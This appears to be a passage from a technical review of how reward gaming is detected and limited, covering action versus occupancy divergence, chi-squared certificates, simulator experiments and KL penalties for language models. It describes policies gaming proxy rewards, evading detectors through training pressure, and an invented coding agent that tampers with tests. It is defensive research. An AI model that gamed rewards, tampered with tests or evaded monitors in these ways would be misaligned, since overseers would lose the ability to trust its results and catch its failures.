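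The new policy loses nine-tenths of the return, but its actions differ little from the trusted policy's. On the ramp, the trusted policy waits 90% of the time and the new one 99.9% of the time, a KL divergence of 0.100 nats. On the highway the two policies do not differ, so the divergence is zero. Weighted by how often the new policy is in each state, the average is about 0.09 nats, compared with 0.635 nats in a single state in the earlier three-action example. The measures used in Polynomaly also give small values. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.03 out of a possible 0.693, and both the mean and the range of the squared Hellinger distance are about 0.04 out of a possible 1.

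The occupancy measures are far apart. Their *L1 distance*, the sum of the absolute differences for the two states, is $0.818+0.818=1.64$, where the maximum is 2. The KL divergence between these state distributions is 1.88 nats, about twenty times the figure for actions.

The trusted policy waits one more step nine times out of ten, so a single wait is ordinary. A hundred waits in a row would be very strange, but the action comparison scores each step separately and then averages the scores. Summing them instead gives about 9 nats over the discounted run, which would be strong evidence that a different policy is controlling the car. However, summing doesn't help a detector that ranks policies on rollouts of equal length, because it multiplies every average by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. A policy with a harmless quirk that adds 0.09 nats at every step would get the same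 total as the car that never merges.

### What action distances can hide

Proposition 3.1 of that first version covers any two thresholds for action divergence, one tiny and one huge, and any loss of return short of total. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every such choice there is an environment, a true reward and a trusted policy for which one policy stays within the tiny threshold but still suffers that loss, while every optimal policy exceeds the huge threshold.

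Suppose the tiny divergence is 0.01 nats, the huge divergence is 5 nats, and the loss is 0.9 where the highest possible return is 1. The construction then sets the discount factor to about 0.9995, so that a run lasts around 2,000 steps. The trusted policy leaves the first state with a probability of about 1% per step, which is soon enough to earn a return above 0.9. The bad policy never leaves and earns nothing. In the second state, the trusted policy nearly always picks an action with reward 0.95 over one with reward 1. An optimal policy always picks the better action, and its average divergence is about 5 nats, 500 times that of the policy that earns nothing. A detector that scored both by their action KL would therefore rate the optimal policy as more suspicious than the bad one.

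The proposition shows that action divergence can be small even when a lot has gone wrong. The environment is artificial, though, and the proposition doesn't imply that such cases are common.

Proposition 3.2 covers occupancy measures. For any environment, any two policies and any reward between 0 and 1,

$$|J(\pi_{\text{trusted}},R)-J(\pi,R)|\ \le\ \sum_{s,a}\left|\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_{\text{trusted}}}(s,a)\right|.$$

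The bound holds because the difference in return is a sum of occupancy differences multiplied by rewards, and no reward is larger than 1. An operator who knows the L1 distance can therefore bound the loss knowing only the true reward's range. If the reward depends only on the state, state occupancies are enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues also show that the limit can't be lowered much, because for every pair of policies there is some reward under which the returns differ by at least half the L1 distance. Half the distance is also the largest difference possible. Both occupancy measures add up to 1, so a policy that spends more time in some places must spend equally less in others, and a reward between 0 and 1 can't penalise both changes in full. In the ramp example, the new policy loses 0.82 in return, exactly half the distance of 1.64, so the true reward there is the worst possible one for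 this change in behaviour. If the reward were the same on the ramp and the highway, the same distance would cause no loss, so a large distance makes a large loss possible but doesn't make it likely.

### Why the horizon matters

An action distance can also limit the loss, but much more weakly. In *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, Xu, Li and Yu (2020) prove that the *total variation distance* between two policies' state-action occupancies is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation distance between their action distributions. Total variation distance is half the L1 distance and runs from 0 to 1. For state occupancies alone, the factor is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

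The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is called the effective planning horizon, the number of steps over which rewards still matter much. It appears because differences between the policies accumulate. Suppose the new policy has a small chance $\varepsilon$ at each step of doing something the trusted one would not have done. After any such step, it may never return to the trusted policy's path. Over a horizon of 100 steps, the chance of at least one such step can approach $100\varepsilon$.

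Xu and colleagues studied imitation, where a network copies an expert and small errors lead it into states the expert never demonstrated. They illustrate the problem with a run whose first choice determines everything after it. The expert picks the good branch 90% of the time and the imitator 85%. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first state takes up 1% of the discounted time, so the average action distance is 0.0005. The distance between the state occupancies is 0.0495, exactly 99 times as large. That is the most their inequality for states allows, so its factor can't be improved.

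The limit also depends on which policy's states are used for the average. In the ramp example, the two policies' action distributions on the ramp are 0.099 apart. Averaging over the trusted policy's states, which are mostly on the highway, gives 0.0091, and multiplying by 99 gives a limit of 0.90, fairly close to the real distance of 0.82. Averaging over the new policy's states gives 0.090 and a limit of 8.9, which is useless because the distance never exceeds 1. Both limits are valid, so an operator could compute both and keep the smaller. The Polynomaly detectors use only the new policy's states.

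To guarantee by this route that a policy loses no more than 0.1 of return at $\gamma=0.99$, an operator would need an average action distance of at most 0.001, which hardly any retrained network would achieve. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise object that when the discount factor is high, as in most realistic environments, action limits imposed during training have to be too small to allow any real improvement.

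### What a correlated proxy adds

Proposition 3.2 makes no use of the proxy reward, although an operator can measure it and presumably chose it for a reason. The 2025 version of the paper brings it in. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $\tilde R$ *r-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if the two have a correlation of $r>0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r.$$

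Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. The requirement excludes scores that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. Training on that score would make the true reward fall, but nobody would describe the result as gaming a proxy. The requirement still leaves room for gaming, because in a state that the base policy almost never visits, the two rewards may differ by any amount with little effect on the correlation.

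The distance that goes with this definition is the *chi-squared divergence* between occupancy measures,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\left(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\right)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence divides by the base policy's occupancy, so visits to states the base policy rarely reaches increase it sharply. Suppose a new policy spends 5% of its time stopped on the ramp, and the base policy spends one part in 100,000 there (both numbers are invented). This state adds about 250 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.43 nats to the KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of the ratio. The chi-squared figure is the relevant one for a worst case, because a state this rare could have a true reward 316 standard deviations below the average without pushing the overall standard deviation above its stated value. Spending 5%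 of the time there would then lower the new policy's average true reward by about 15.8 standard deviations, the square root of 250.

Theorem 5.1 combines the two. Write $b$ for the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $a$ for its gain in true reward, each in standard deviations of the reward in question. For any policy that never takes the base policy somewhere entirely new, meaning that $\mu_\pi$ is zero wherever $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is zero,

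$$a\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(b-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{base}})}\right).$$

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product of two quantities above by the product of their root-mean-square values.

1. Standardise both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.
2. Split the standardised proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus a leftover part. The leftover is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance $1-r^2$.
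3. Let $w=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}}-1$ be the new policy's relative excess of visits to each state-action pair. The policy's gain in any reward is the average of $w$ times that reward, taken under the base policy. So $b$ equals $ra$ plus the average of $w$ times the leftover.
4. The root-mean-square size of $w$ is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the last term is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

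The leftover is the part of the proxy that a policy can raise without doing anything useful, such as the average speed gained by keeping cars off the highway. In the worst case, the policy differs from the base policy only in ways that raise the leftover.

### The bound as a certificate

An operator can use the theorem to certify a trained policy by measuring the proxy gain, estimating the chi-squared divergence and supplying a value for the correlation. If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy has higher true reward than the base policy, even though nobody has measured that reward for the new policy.

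*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* contains a sharper version. It solves for the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation, and the resulting bound is

$$a\ \ge\ rb-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-b^2}.$$

The table applies both bounds to a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation. The last column gives the highest true gain consistent with the measurements. It isn't in either paper, but follows from applying the same inequality in the opposite direction.

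| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain, Theorem 5.1 | Guaranteed true gain, sharper bound | Highest possible true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 | 1.84 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −0.90 | 2.50 |

The table starts at a divergence of 1 because a policy can't gain one standard deviation of proxy reward with less, so 0.5 is the highest guarantee possible from Theorem 5.1 here. Both guarantees fall to zero at the same divergence, about 2.78 here and $b^2/(1-r^2)$ in general. For a proxy gain of two standard deviations, that divergence would be 11.1.

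A policy past the cut-off may still be excellent. At a divergence of 9, the true gain could be anything from a loss of 0.9 standard deviations to a gain of 2.5, and the certificate cannot narrow that range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related point with small environments in which some policy does improve on the base policy but the bound does not guarantee any improvement. A missing guarantee is therefore not proof of gaming. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the certificate failed would flag every policy that had moved far from the base policy for a good reason. It would also flag policies that had changed in ways that affect neither reward, because every change adds to the chi-squared divergence but only some changes add to the proxy gain.

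The divergence that the certificate allows depends heavily on the correlation $r$. The experiments in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* use values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin dosing. These values come from a search for the best worst-case results, not from measured correlations, but they show the range a practitioner might consider. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the cut-off is 5.26 at a correlation of 0.9 and only 1.10 at 0.3. The divergence for that gain is always at least 1, so a traffic policy could be certified only if almost all of its change in behaviour served the proxy. According to the same paper, $r$ can only be estimated approximately. If the correlation is 0.8, a policy at a divergence of 2 has a guaranteed gain of 0.20, but if it is really 0.6, the policy may be losing 0.20.

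To estimate $r$, someone must judge the true reward on a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and that sample contains no information about places the base policy doesn't go. The worst-case true reward in those places can be arbitrarily low, so both bounds exclude policies that visit them.

The chi-squared divergence is also an estimate. Large environments have too many states to list, so researchers train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the two policies' visits apart, and they estimate the ratio of occupancies from its output. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reports that the discriminators in the earlier experiments had too little training, and that policies continued to visit some places that the base policy rarely or never reached. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, even better-trained discriminators found no such places,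 though the paper notes that they may have missed rare events. Missing them would be dangerous, because underestimating the divergence produces an unwarranted certificate for the policy. The paper's error bound for the ratio shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples.

A valid certificate is still relative to the base policy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies language models trained on automatically checked answers, finds that KL divergence has the same limitation, since a small divergence keeps the rate of gaming low only if the reference's own rate is low. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that staying close to a poor reference holds down the new policy's performance.

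### No such guarantee from actions alone

Chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures is harder to compute than a distance between action distributions, so it would be convenient if a cleverly chosen action distance could take its place in Theorem 5.1. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Theorem A.5 that this can't work for any *f-divergence*. An f-divergence has the form

$$D_f(P\|Q)=\sum_a Q(a)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}\right),$$

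where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Different choices of $f$ give the KL, chi-squared and Jensen–Shannon divergences and the squared Hellinger distance. However one weights it, a penalty on such a divergence between action distributions doesn't guarantee that a policy with a good penalised score avoids a loss of true reward.

The proof uses an environment with four states. In one of them, the base policy leaves with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, and the new policy doubles this to $2(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the policies leave 1% and 2% of the time, and the KL divergence between their actions in that state is 0.0039 nats. At $\gamma=0.999$, the divergence is 0.0004 nats, and it approaches zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and the horizon grows.

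The effect on where the policy spends its time does not shrink. For a run that starts in that state and never returns to it, doubling the leaving probability raises the share of discounted time spent elsewhere from about one half to about two thirds, at either discount factor. If proxy reward is high and true reward is low where the policy goes, it gains proxy reward and loses true reward by amounts that stay roughly constant while the penalty vanishes, so any fixed weight on the penalty is too small once the horizon is long enough. The two rewards can still have the required correlation if they agree in other states.

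The result is compatible with the inequality of Xu and colleagues, which allows for the horizon through its factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ and assumes a reward of limited size. They also show that the same f-divergences do limit the loss when they compare occupancy measures, with the loss growing at most in proportion to the square root of the divergence. So the weakness lies in comparing actions, and a different formula for the distance won't cure it. (Language models trained in the usual way are an exception, because for them the KL divergences between actions and between occupancy measures coincide.)

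This result applies to the Polynomaly detectors that average the Jensen–Shannon divergence or the squared Hellinger distance over a rollout. No threshold for them keeps the loss small in every environment, because a policy can have a detector score arbitrarily close to zero and still do badly. Taking the range instead of the mean doesn't help here, because the policy in this construction doesn't differ much from the reference at any step.

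An action-based detector can still rank policies well in a particular simulator, as the range did in the pandemic simulator. But a low score alone isn't enough to rule out reward gaming, and it is weaker evidence the longer the task. A detector that compares occupancy measures avoids this problem, though it has to run the trusted policy as well as the new one to find out which states the trusted policy would visit.

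## Experiments on training runs: comparing actions against comparing visited states

The theorems support comparing the states that policies visit, but they concern worst cases and do not establish how often those cases arise. In the first version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether occupancy divergence or action divergence better predicted reward gaming in their own training runs. Occupancy divergence did better in all four simulators, though in one by only two percentage points.

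### The detection test

Three of the four simulators model traffic, the pandemic and insulin dosing. In the insulin simulator, the policy doses a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of treatment. In the fourth simulator, a small grid, an agent waters tomatoes. One square contains a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered to the agent, so standing there earns a high proxy reward and no true reward.

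Each simulator has its own trusted policy. The traffic policy is a network that imitates a standard model of human driving, and the insulin policy imitates a conventional feedback controller. The pandemic policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used. For the tomato simulator, the researchers trained a policy on the true reward and then made it act at random 10% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

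Each training run was divided into ten segments. For each segment, the KL divergence between the current and trusted policies was measured twice, once on their action distributions and once on their occupancy measures. A segment counted as gaming if the current policy earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the trusted policy. The table gives each divergence's AUROC for detecting gaming, with the largest difference between the two AUROCs first.

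| Simulator | AUROC, action KL | AUROC, occupancy KL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 79% | 99% | 20 points |
| Pandemic | 82% | 94% | 12 points |
| Tomato grid | 89% | 100% | 11 points |
| Traffic | 98% | 100% | 2 points |

In the glucose simulator, action divergence misorders about 21 of every 100 pairs of one gaming and one acceptable segment, while occupancy divergence misorders about one. In the traffic experiments, action divergence leaves little room for improvement. A car that parks on the ramp evidently acts quite unlike a human driver, so tiny changes in actions that ruin the return mostly did not arise there.

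The 2025 version of the paper omits this table. It supports occupancy measures with the theorems and with experiments that use the divergence as a penalty during training. It also recommends replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence, which has the best theoretical support. The AUROC test covered only KL, so these experiments don't measure how well chi-squared detects reward gaming.

### How a discriminator estimates the divergence

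Computing an action divergence requires only the probabilities that the two policy networks output. To compute an occupancy divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues rely on the discriminator, a separate network that learns to tell the two policies' visits apart.

The discriminator receives a state and an action and outputs a number $d(s,a)$. Training pushes the number up for pairs that came from the new policy $\pi$ and down for pairs from the trusted policy, by minimising

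$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+e^{-d(s,a)}\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{trusted}}}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+e^{d(s,a)}\right)\right].$$

This is the ordinary loss for a classifier with two classes. With equal amounts of data from both policies, the best possible output is the logarithm of the odds that a pair came from the new one:

$$d(s,a)=\log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{trusted}}(s,a)}.$$

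Averaging $d$ over the new policy's visits gives the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, and averaging $e^d-1$ over the same visits gives the chi-squared divergence.

In the example of the car that waits on the ramp, the new policy spends 91.0% of its discounted time on the ramp and the trusted policy spends 9.2%, so a perfect discriminator outputs 2.29 for the ramp and −2.31 for the highway. The average of these outputs, weighted by the new policy's time in each state, is the KL divergence of 1.88 nats found earlier. The chi-squared divergence is about 8.0. If the discriminator wrongly output 3.29 for the ramp, the KL estimate would rise by about half, to 2.79, while the chi-squared estimate would nearly triple, to 23.5, because it uses the exponential of the output, which magnifies errors most in states the new policy visits far more often than the trusted one.

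Because of this sensitivity, Laidlaw and colleagues drop the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating the chi-squared divergence. They also limit how much the discriminator can add to or subtract from the reward at each step. Without that limit, numerical errors stopped training, but making it ten times looser or tighter changed the results little. Dropping the top 1% is sensible for keeping training stable, but it could be harmful when the divergence is used to detect reward gaming. If a policy spends half a percent of its time in states the trusted policy almost never visits, its score could leave out those visits.

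In a check on one policy in the glucose simulator, the discriminator's output matched the correct log ratio well. However, a later study found that the discriminators in these experiments were not trained enough.

The discriminator is small, with two layers of 256 units. Collecting the data takes more computation. Each round of training used 3,000 simulator steps for the tomato grid, 3,860 for the pandemic, 40,000 for traffic and 100,000 for glucose, and a run lasted between 250 and 500 rounds. A traffic run therefore took 10 million steps and a glucose run took 50 million. The published procedure also collects as many rollouts from the trusted policy as from the new one in every round, which roughly doubles the number of simulator steps.

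An operator who only wants to check a finished policy needs one set of rollouts from each policy and one discriminator. The operator can reuse the trusted policy's rollouts for the next check. It is unclear how small the sets can be, because the paper's sensitivity tests vary the order of training and the limit on the discriminator's output but not the amount of data.

The occupancy estimate needs only records of states and actions, not the policies' action probabilities, so a log of human driving could replace the trusted policy network. An action detector can't use such a log directly, because it needs the actions the trusted driver would have taken in states that only the new policy reaches.

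### Why these rates are higher than Polynomaly's

Like Polynomaly's ontological on-ramp subtask, the newer traffic test uses average speed as a flawed proxy for commute time. Polynomaly's best detector reached an AUROC of 71.4% on that subtask, while action KL alone reached 98% in the newer test. Both detectors compare actions, so the move from actions to visited states can't explain most of the gap. The two tests also use different distance formulas, but their sets of policies differ far more.

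The newer test contains extreme cases. Without any penalty, the traffic policy finished with a true reward of −57.4 thousand, about 25 times worse than the trusted policy's −2.28 thousand. All these rewards are negative, so closer to zero is better. The ratio is about 8 for glucose and about 2.4 for the pandemic simulator, which has the mildest gaming of the three and also the lowest AUROC for occupancy divergence.

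Many of the acceptable cases were probably easy as well. In the three larger simulators, training starts from a copy of the trusted policy, so the policy has had little time to move away from it in early segments. Most runs also penalized divergence, and a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference throughout. This setup nearly guarantees that these segments have small divergences and no gaming. Polynomaly's acceptable policies, by contrast, are separately trained networks of various sizes, which can differ from the trusted one in many harmless ways.

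The two groups were far apart in the traffic runs with an action penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 14 strengths of this penalty. At the eight weakest, the median true reward at the end of training was −45.7 thousand or worse, while at the six strongest it was −2.15 thousand or better, which beats the trusted policy. Someone could have predicted the outcome of a typical run from the strength of the penalty, without measuring any distance.

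Polynomaly's labels compare the policies with one another and exclude ambiguous cases, whereas here a formula compares each segment with the trusted policy. A segment identical to the trusted policy therefore can't count as gaming. This relates the label to distance from that policy, which helps the detector. But the formula also makes the test harder, because it keeps borderline cases and labels a policy that has lost both proxy and true reward as not gaming, even though such a policy may be very far from the trusted one.

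The sample is also larger than Polynomaly's. Three kinds of penalty, 14 strengths and five random seeds make 210 runs per simulator, or 2,100 segments if the test used them all. These provide less evidence than 2,100 independent segments would, because neighbouring segments of one run come from nearly the same policy and runs with similar settings tend to end alike. The published AUROCs have no error bars.

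Occupancy divergence still has the advantage within the test, because both measures were tested on the same segments, but the mix of penalties may have exaggerated it. Two of the three kinds of penalty acted on occupancy divergence. Under these, a policy can stay among familiar states while its actions differ freely, and each such segment counts as a false alarm for the action detector. The third kind reduced action divergence directly, so a policy that gamed despite it would tend to have an unusually low action score. A separate AUROC for runs without any penalty would show how the two measures compare on policies not trained to resemble the reference.

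### Divergence as a penalty

Training with a penalty means maximising

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_{\text{trusted}}),$$

where $D$ is the chosen divergence and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (For chi-squared occupancy divergence, the theory calls for its square root.) Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a short talk about the work, describes the aim as staying within the range of behaviour for which the proxy was designed.

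For an occupancy penalty, the algorithm alternates between training the discriminator on fresh rollouts from both policies and training the policy on a penalized reward. This reward is the proxy reward at each step minus a term based on the discriminator's output. With KL divergence, the term is $\lambda d(s,a)$. The policy therefore loses reward in states the trusted policy rarely visits.

The following table gives the median true reward over five runs for each chi-squared penalty at its best strength. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

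| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| Trusted policy, no further training | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, action penalty | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| Proxy, state occupancy penalty | −2.18 | −54.3 | −10.68 |
| Proxy, state-action occupancy penalty | −1.15 | −47.5 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

For glucose, the state-action occupancy penalty closes about 86% of the gap between the trusted policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The action penalty only prevents the disaster. Its median result did not beat the trusted policy in any of the 21 settings Laidlaw and colleagues tried, across both chi-squared and KL. In traffic, the action penalty does almost as well as the occupancy penalty. In the pandemic simulator, even the better occupancy penalty closes only about 16% of the gap.

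This fits the detection test, in which action divergence was the poorest predictor for glucose and nearly perfect for traffic. The action penalty also compares worst with the penalty on visited states in glucose, while the two are close in traffic. The detection test drew on the same programme of training runs, with KL penalties in place of chi-squared, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be from independent experiments.

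Some failures also don't show up in the medians. At one strength of the state-action occupancy penalty in traffic, the median was a good −1.35 thousand, but the standard deviation over the five runs was 30 thousand, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. A penalty can also be too strong. The strongest chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy for glucose gave −113.3 thousand, well below the trusted policy's −72.6 thousand, although in theory a very strong penalty should bring the policy back to the trusted policy. Errors in the discriminator may be the cause, since at that strength they would outweigh the proxy reward.

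Laidlaw and colleagues also reversed the penalty. They trained one policy on the proxy without a penalty, so that it learned to game the proxy, and then rewarded a second policy for diverging from the first. In the traffic environment, with state-action occupancy divergence, the best median was −1.06 thousand, slightly better than any result in the table above for training on the proxy. The standard deviation was 23 thousand, so this method was unreliable too.

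### Choosing the strength without the true reward

Picking the best strength in the table requires the true reward, which an operator often lacks. The first version of the paper suggests a rule that uses only the measured divergence. The operator trains at a series of strengths, from weak to strong, and picks the one at which the divergence falls most compared with the next weaker strength. The reasoning is that a gaming policy is far from the trusted policy and an acceptable one is near it, so the largest fall should mark the point at which gaming stops.

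The next table shows the true reward under this rule, with KL penalties.

| Simulator | Trusted policy | Action divergence | State occupancy | State-action occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 4.59 | 6.89 | 6.84 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −55.10 | −1.34 | −1.25 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −459.9 | −158.7 | −181.7 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −23.10 | −10.60 | −11.88 |

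The rule picks a strength that beats the trusted policy in three of the four simulators when it uses occupancy divergence, but one that does worse than the trusted policy in all four when it uses action divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the occupancy results as close to those at the best strength, but in the glucose simulator the state-action version reached −181.7 thousand when −48.9 thousand was possible. That result is two and a half times as bad as the trusted policy's.

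A likely reason is that gaming fades gradually in the glucose simulator. As the state-action penalty increases through five strengths, the median true reward rises from −364 thousand to −182, −101, −62 and −49 thousand. In traffic, one increase in the penalty raises it from −53.4 to −1.25 thousand. The rule depends on a sudden change, and in the glucose simulator the largest fall in divergence came while the policy was still gaming.

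An operator setting an alarm threshold faces the same difficulty. The 99% AUROC for glucose means that some threshold would separate gaming from acceptable segments very well, but it doesn't help the operator find that threshold. Looking for a natural gap in the divergences would probably fail in this simulator for the same reason the rule failed.

### From penalty to alarm

A penalty can succeed even if it discourages harmless novelty along with gaming, because training still ends with an acceptable policy, though it may have improved less than it could have. An alarm triggered by both produces false positives, and someone has to investigate each of them. The glucose result shows that penalizing occupancy divergence still allows at least one kind of improvement, but the penalty experiments don't measure how many good policies an alarm based on the same divergence would flag.

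An accurate alarm can also achieve little, depending on the response to it. One response is to halt training and keep the best policy so far. Laidlaw and colleagues tested an ideal version of this by using the true reward to pick the best moment in each unpenalised run. The result was −2.24 thousand in traffic, barely above the trusted policy, and −78.3 thousand for glucose, slightly below it. In these two simulators, a perfect alarm would therefore have gained almost nothing beyond a warning to return to the trusted policy. In the pandemic simulator, halting at the best moment gave −9.18, better than any of the penalties, so a well-timed alarm could have been worth more there.

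Using one measure for both purposes also carries the risk of training against a detector, which the Polynomaly paper warns about. A policy can lower its score by returning to familiar behaviour, as intended, or by gaming in a way that the detector misses.

How a policy evades detection depends on the detector's weakness. Action divergence is computed exactly, so the policy can't exploit estimation error, but small changes to its actions can add up to a large change in which states it visits. A discriminator that compares visited states can detect that change, but it is a trained network and can be wrong about states that were rare in its training data. Retraining it every round helps, because its next batch of data includes the states the policy has just moved into. A detector that stays fixed during training isn't corrected this way, and none of these experiments tested one.

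When a policy has trained with an action penalty, a small action divergence is evidence that the penalty worked, but only weak evidence that the policy isn't gaming. A measure that wasn't used in training would be a more informative check. For an occupancy penalty, this could be a discriminator trained from scratch on new rollouts.

Leaving the detector out of the objective reduces this pressure but doesn't always remove it. Suppose an operator discards every policy the alarm flags and trains another. If every attempt produces a gaming policy and the alarm has an independent one-in-twenty chance of missing each, one will get past the alarm after twenty attempts on average.

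## Language models: distance from the starting model as a warning sign

In a simulator, someone has to find or build a trusted policy. In reinforcement learning on a language model, the model from before this training is already available as a candidate. Developers routinely measure the KL divergence between the trained model and this starting model. Under some rewards, however, a model can game the reward without limit while barely diverging from the starting model.

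### Computing the divergence token by token

A language model writes a reply one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each one, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one at random using those probabilities. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the proxy reward comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's comparisons of replies to predict which ones they prefer. The reward model scores the finished reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

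Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi$ the trained one, $x$ a prompt and $y$ a reply with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})}.$$

Here is the sum for a four-token reply, with invented probabilities.

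| Token | Trained model | Starting model | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.099 |
| question | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.118 |
| ! | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.134 |
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.223 |
| Whole reply | 0.0864 | 0.0280 | 1.127 |

The trained model is about three times as likely as the starting model to write this reply. To estimate the KL divergence, a programmer samples many replies from the trained model, scores each with both models and averages the log-ratios. Training produces the replies anyway, so the only extra computation is running the starting model on them.

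A small divergence per token can add up to a large one per reply, so it matters which one a published figure measures. For example, 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 300 tokens, which makes a typical reply about twenty times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one.

As in the simulators, developers usually subtract a penalty from the proxy reward, here $\beta$ times the KL divergence per reply. The best possible policy under this penalty has a simple form, in which $r$ is the proxy reward:

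$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, if one reply scores 2 points more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities under the starting model by 7.4. With $\beta=0.1$, it multiplies the ratio by nearly 500 million, so a weak penalty lets training concentrate probability on whatever replies the reward model scores highest.

Developers can also use the same divergence as a gauge during training. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a reward model should make only small errors on replies like those it learned from, so a policy that stays near the starting model should get sound guidance. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall once the divergence grew too large. Some developers, however, adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence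 near a target, in which case a steady divergence shows only that the adjustment is working.

### Single replies and longer tasks

In the traffic and insulin simulators, comparing actions could miss a large change in the states that a policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can't happen for single replies, under either of two ways of describing the task.

One description treats the prompt as the only state and the whole reply as one action. The prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the policy. If $\mu_0(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$, the occupancy of a prompt and reply is $\mu_0(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$ for the trained model and $\mu_0(x)\,\pi_0(y\mid x)$ for the starting one. The factor $\mu_0(x)$ cancels in the ratio of occupancies, leaving the ratio of action probabilities, so the occupancy divergence equals the action-distribution divergence. This is their Lemma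 A.6, and it holds for every f-divergence, including chi-squared.

The other description treats each token as an action and all the text so far as the state. Lemma A.7 shows that the KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between token distributions. The lemma requires that the environment is deterministic and that only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Text meets both requirements because adding a token has only one possible result, and a piece of text can be produced only by adding its tokens in order.

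The example of the car waiting on the ramp doesn't meet the second requirement, because the ramp is the same state after one wait or a hundred. If the state included everything the car had done so far, the occupancy KL would rise from 1.88 nats to 9.1 nats, which equals the discounted sum of the action divergences.

Agents that run commands or search the web meet neither requirement. A search engine can return different results for the same query, and many different series of commands can produce the same files. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two kinds of divergence to differ once developers trained language models on tool use and conversations of many turns. Whether they differ depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the full transcript, including everything the tools returned, the summed action KL still matches the occupancy KL, because the probability of a tool's response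 doesn't depend on which model called it. The two differ when the state is only the resulting files, which are usually what people care about.

As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 200 steps to complete a programming task, and training raises its chance of tampering with the tests from 0.01% to 0.5% per step. The action divergence is only 0.015 nats per step, or 2.9 nats per task, but the share of tasks that end with altered tests rises from 2% to 63%. A change in how the agent words its commands could also produce 2.9 nats without affecting the final files. A monitor that compared the final files would distinguish the two cases, with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats for the tampering and zero for the wording change.

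### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

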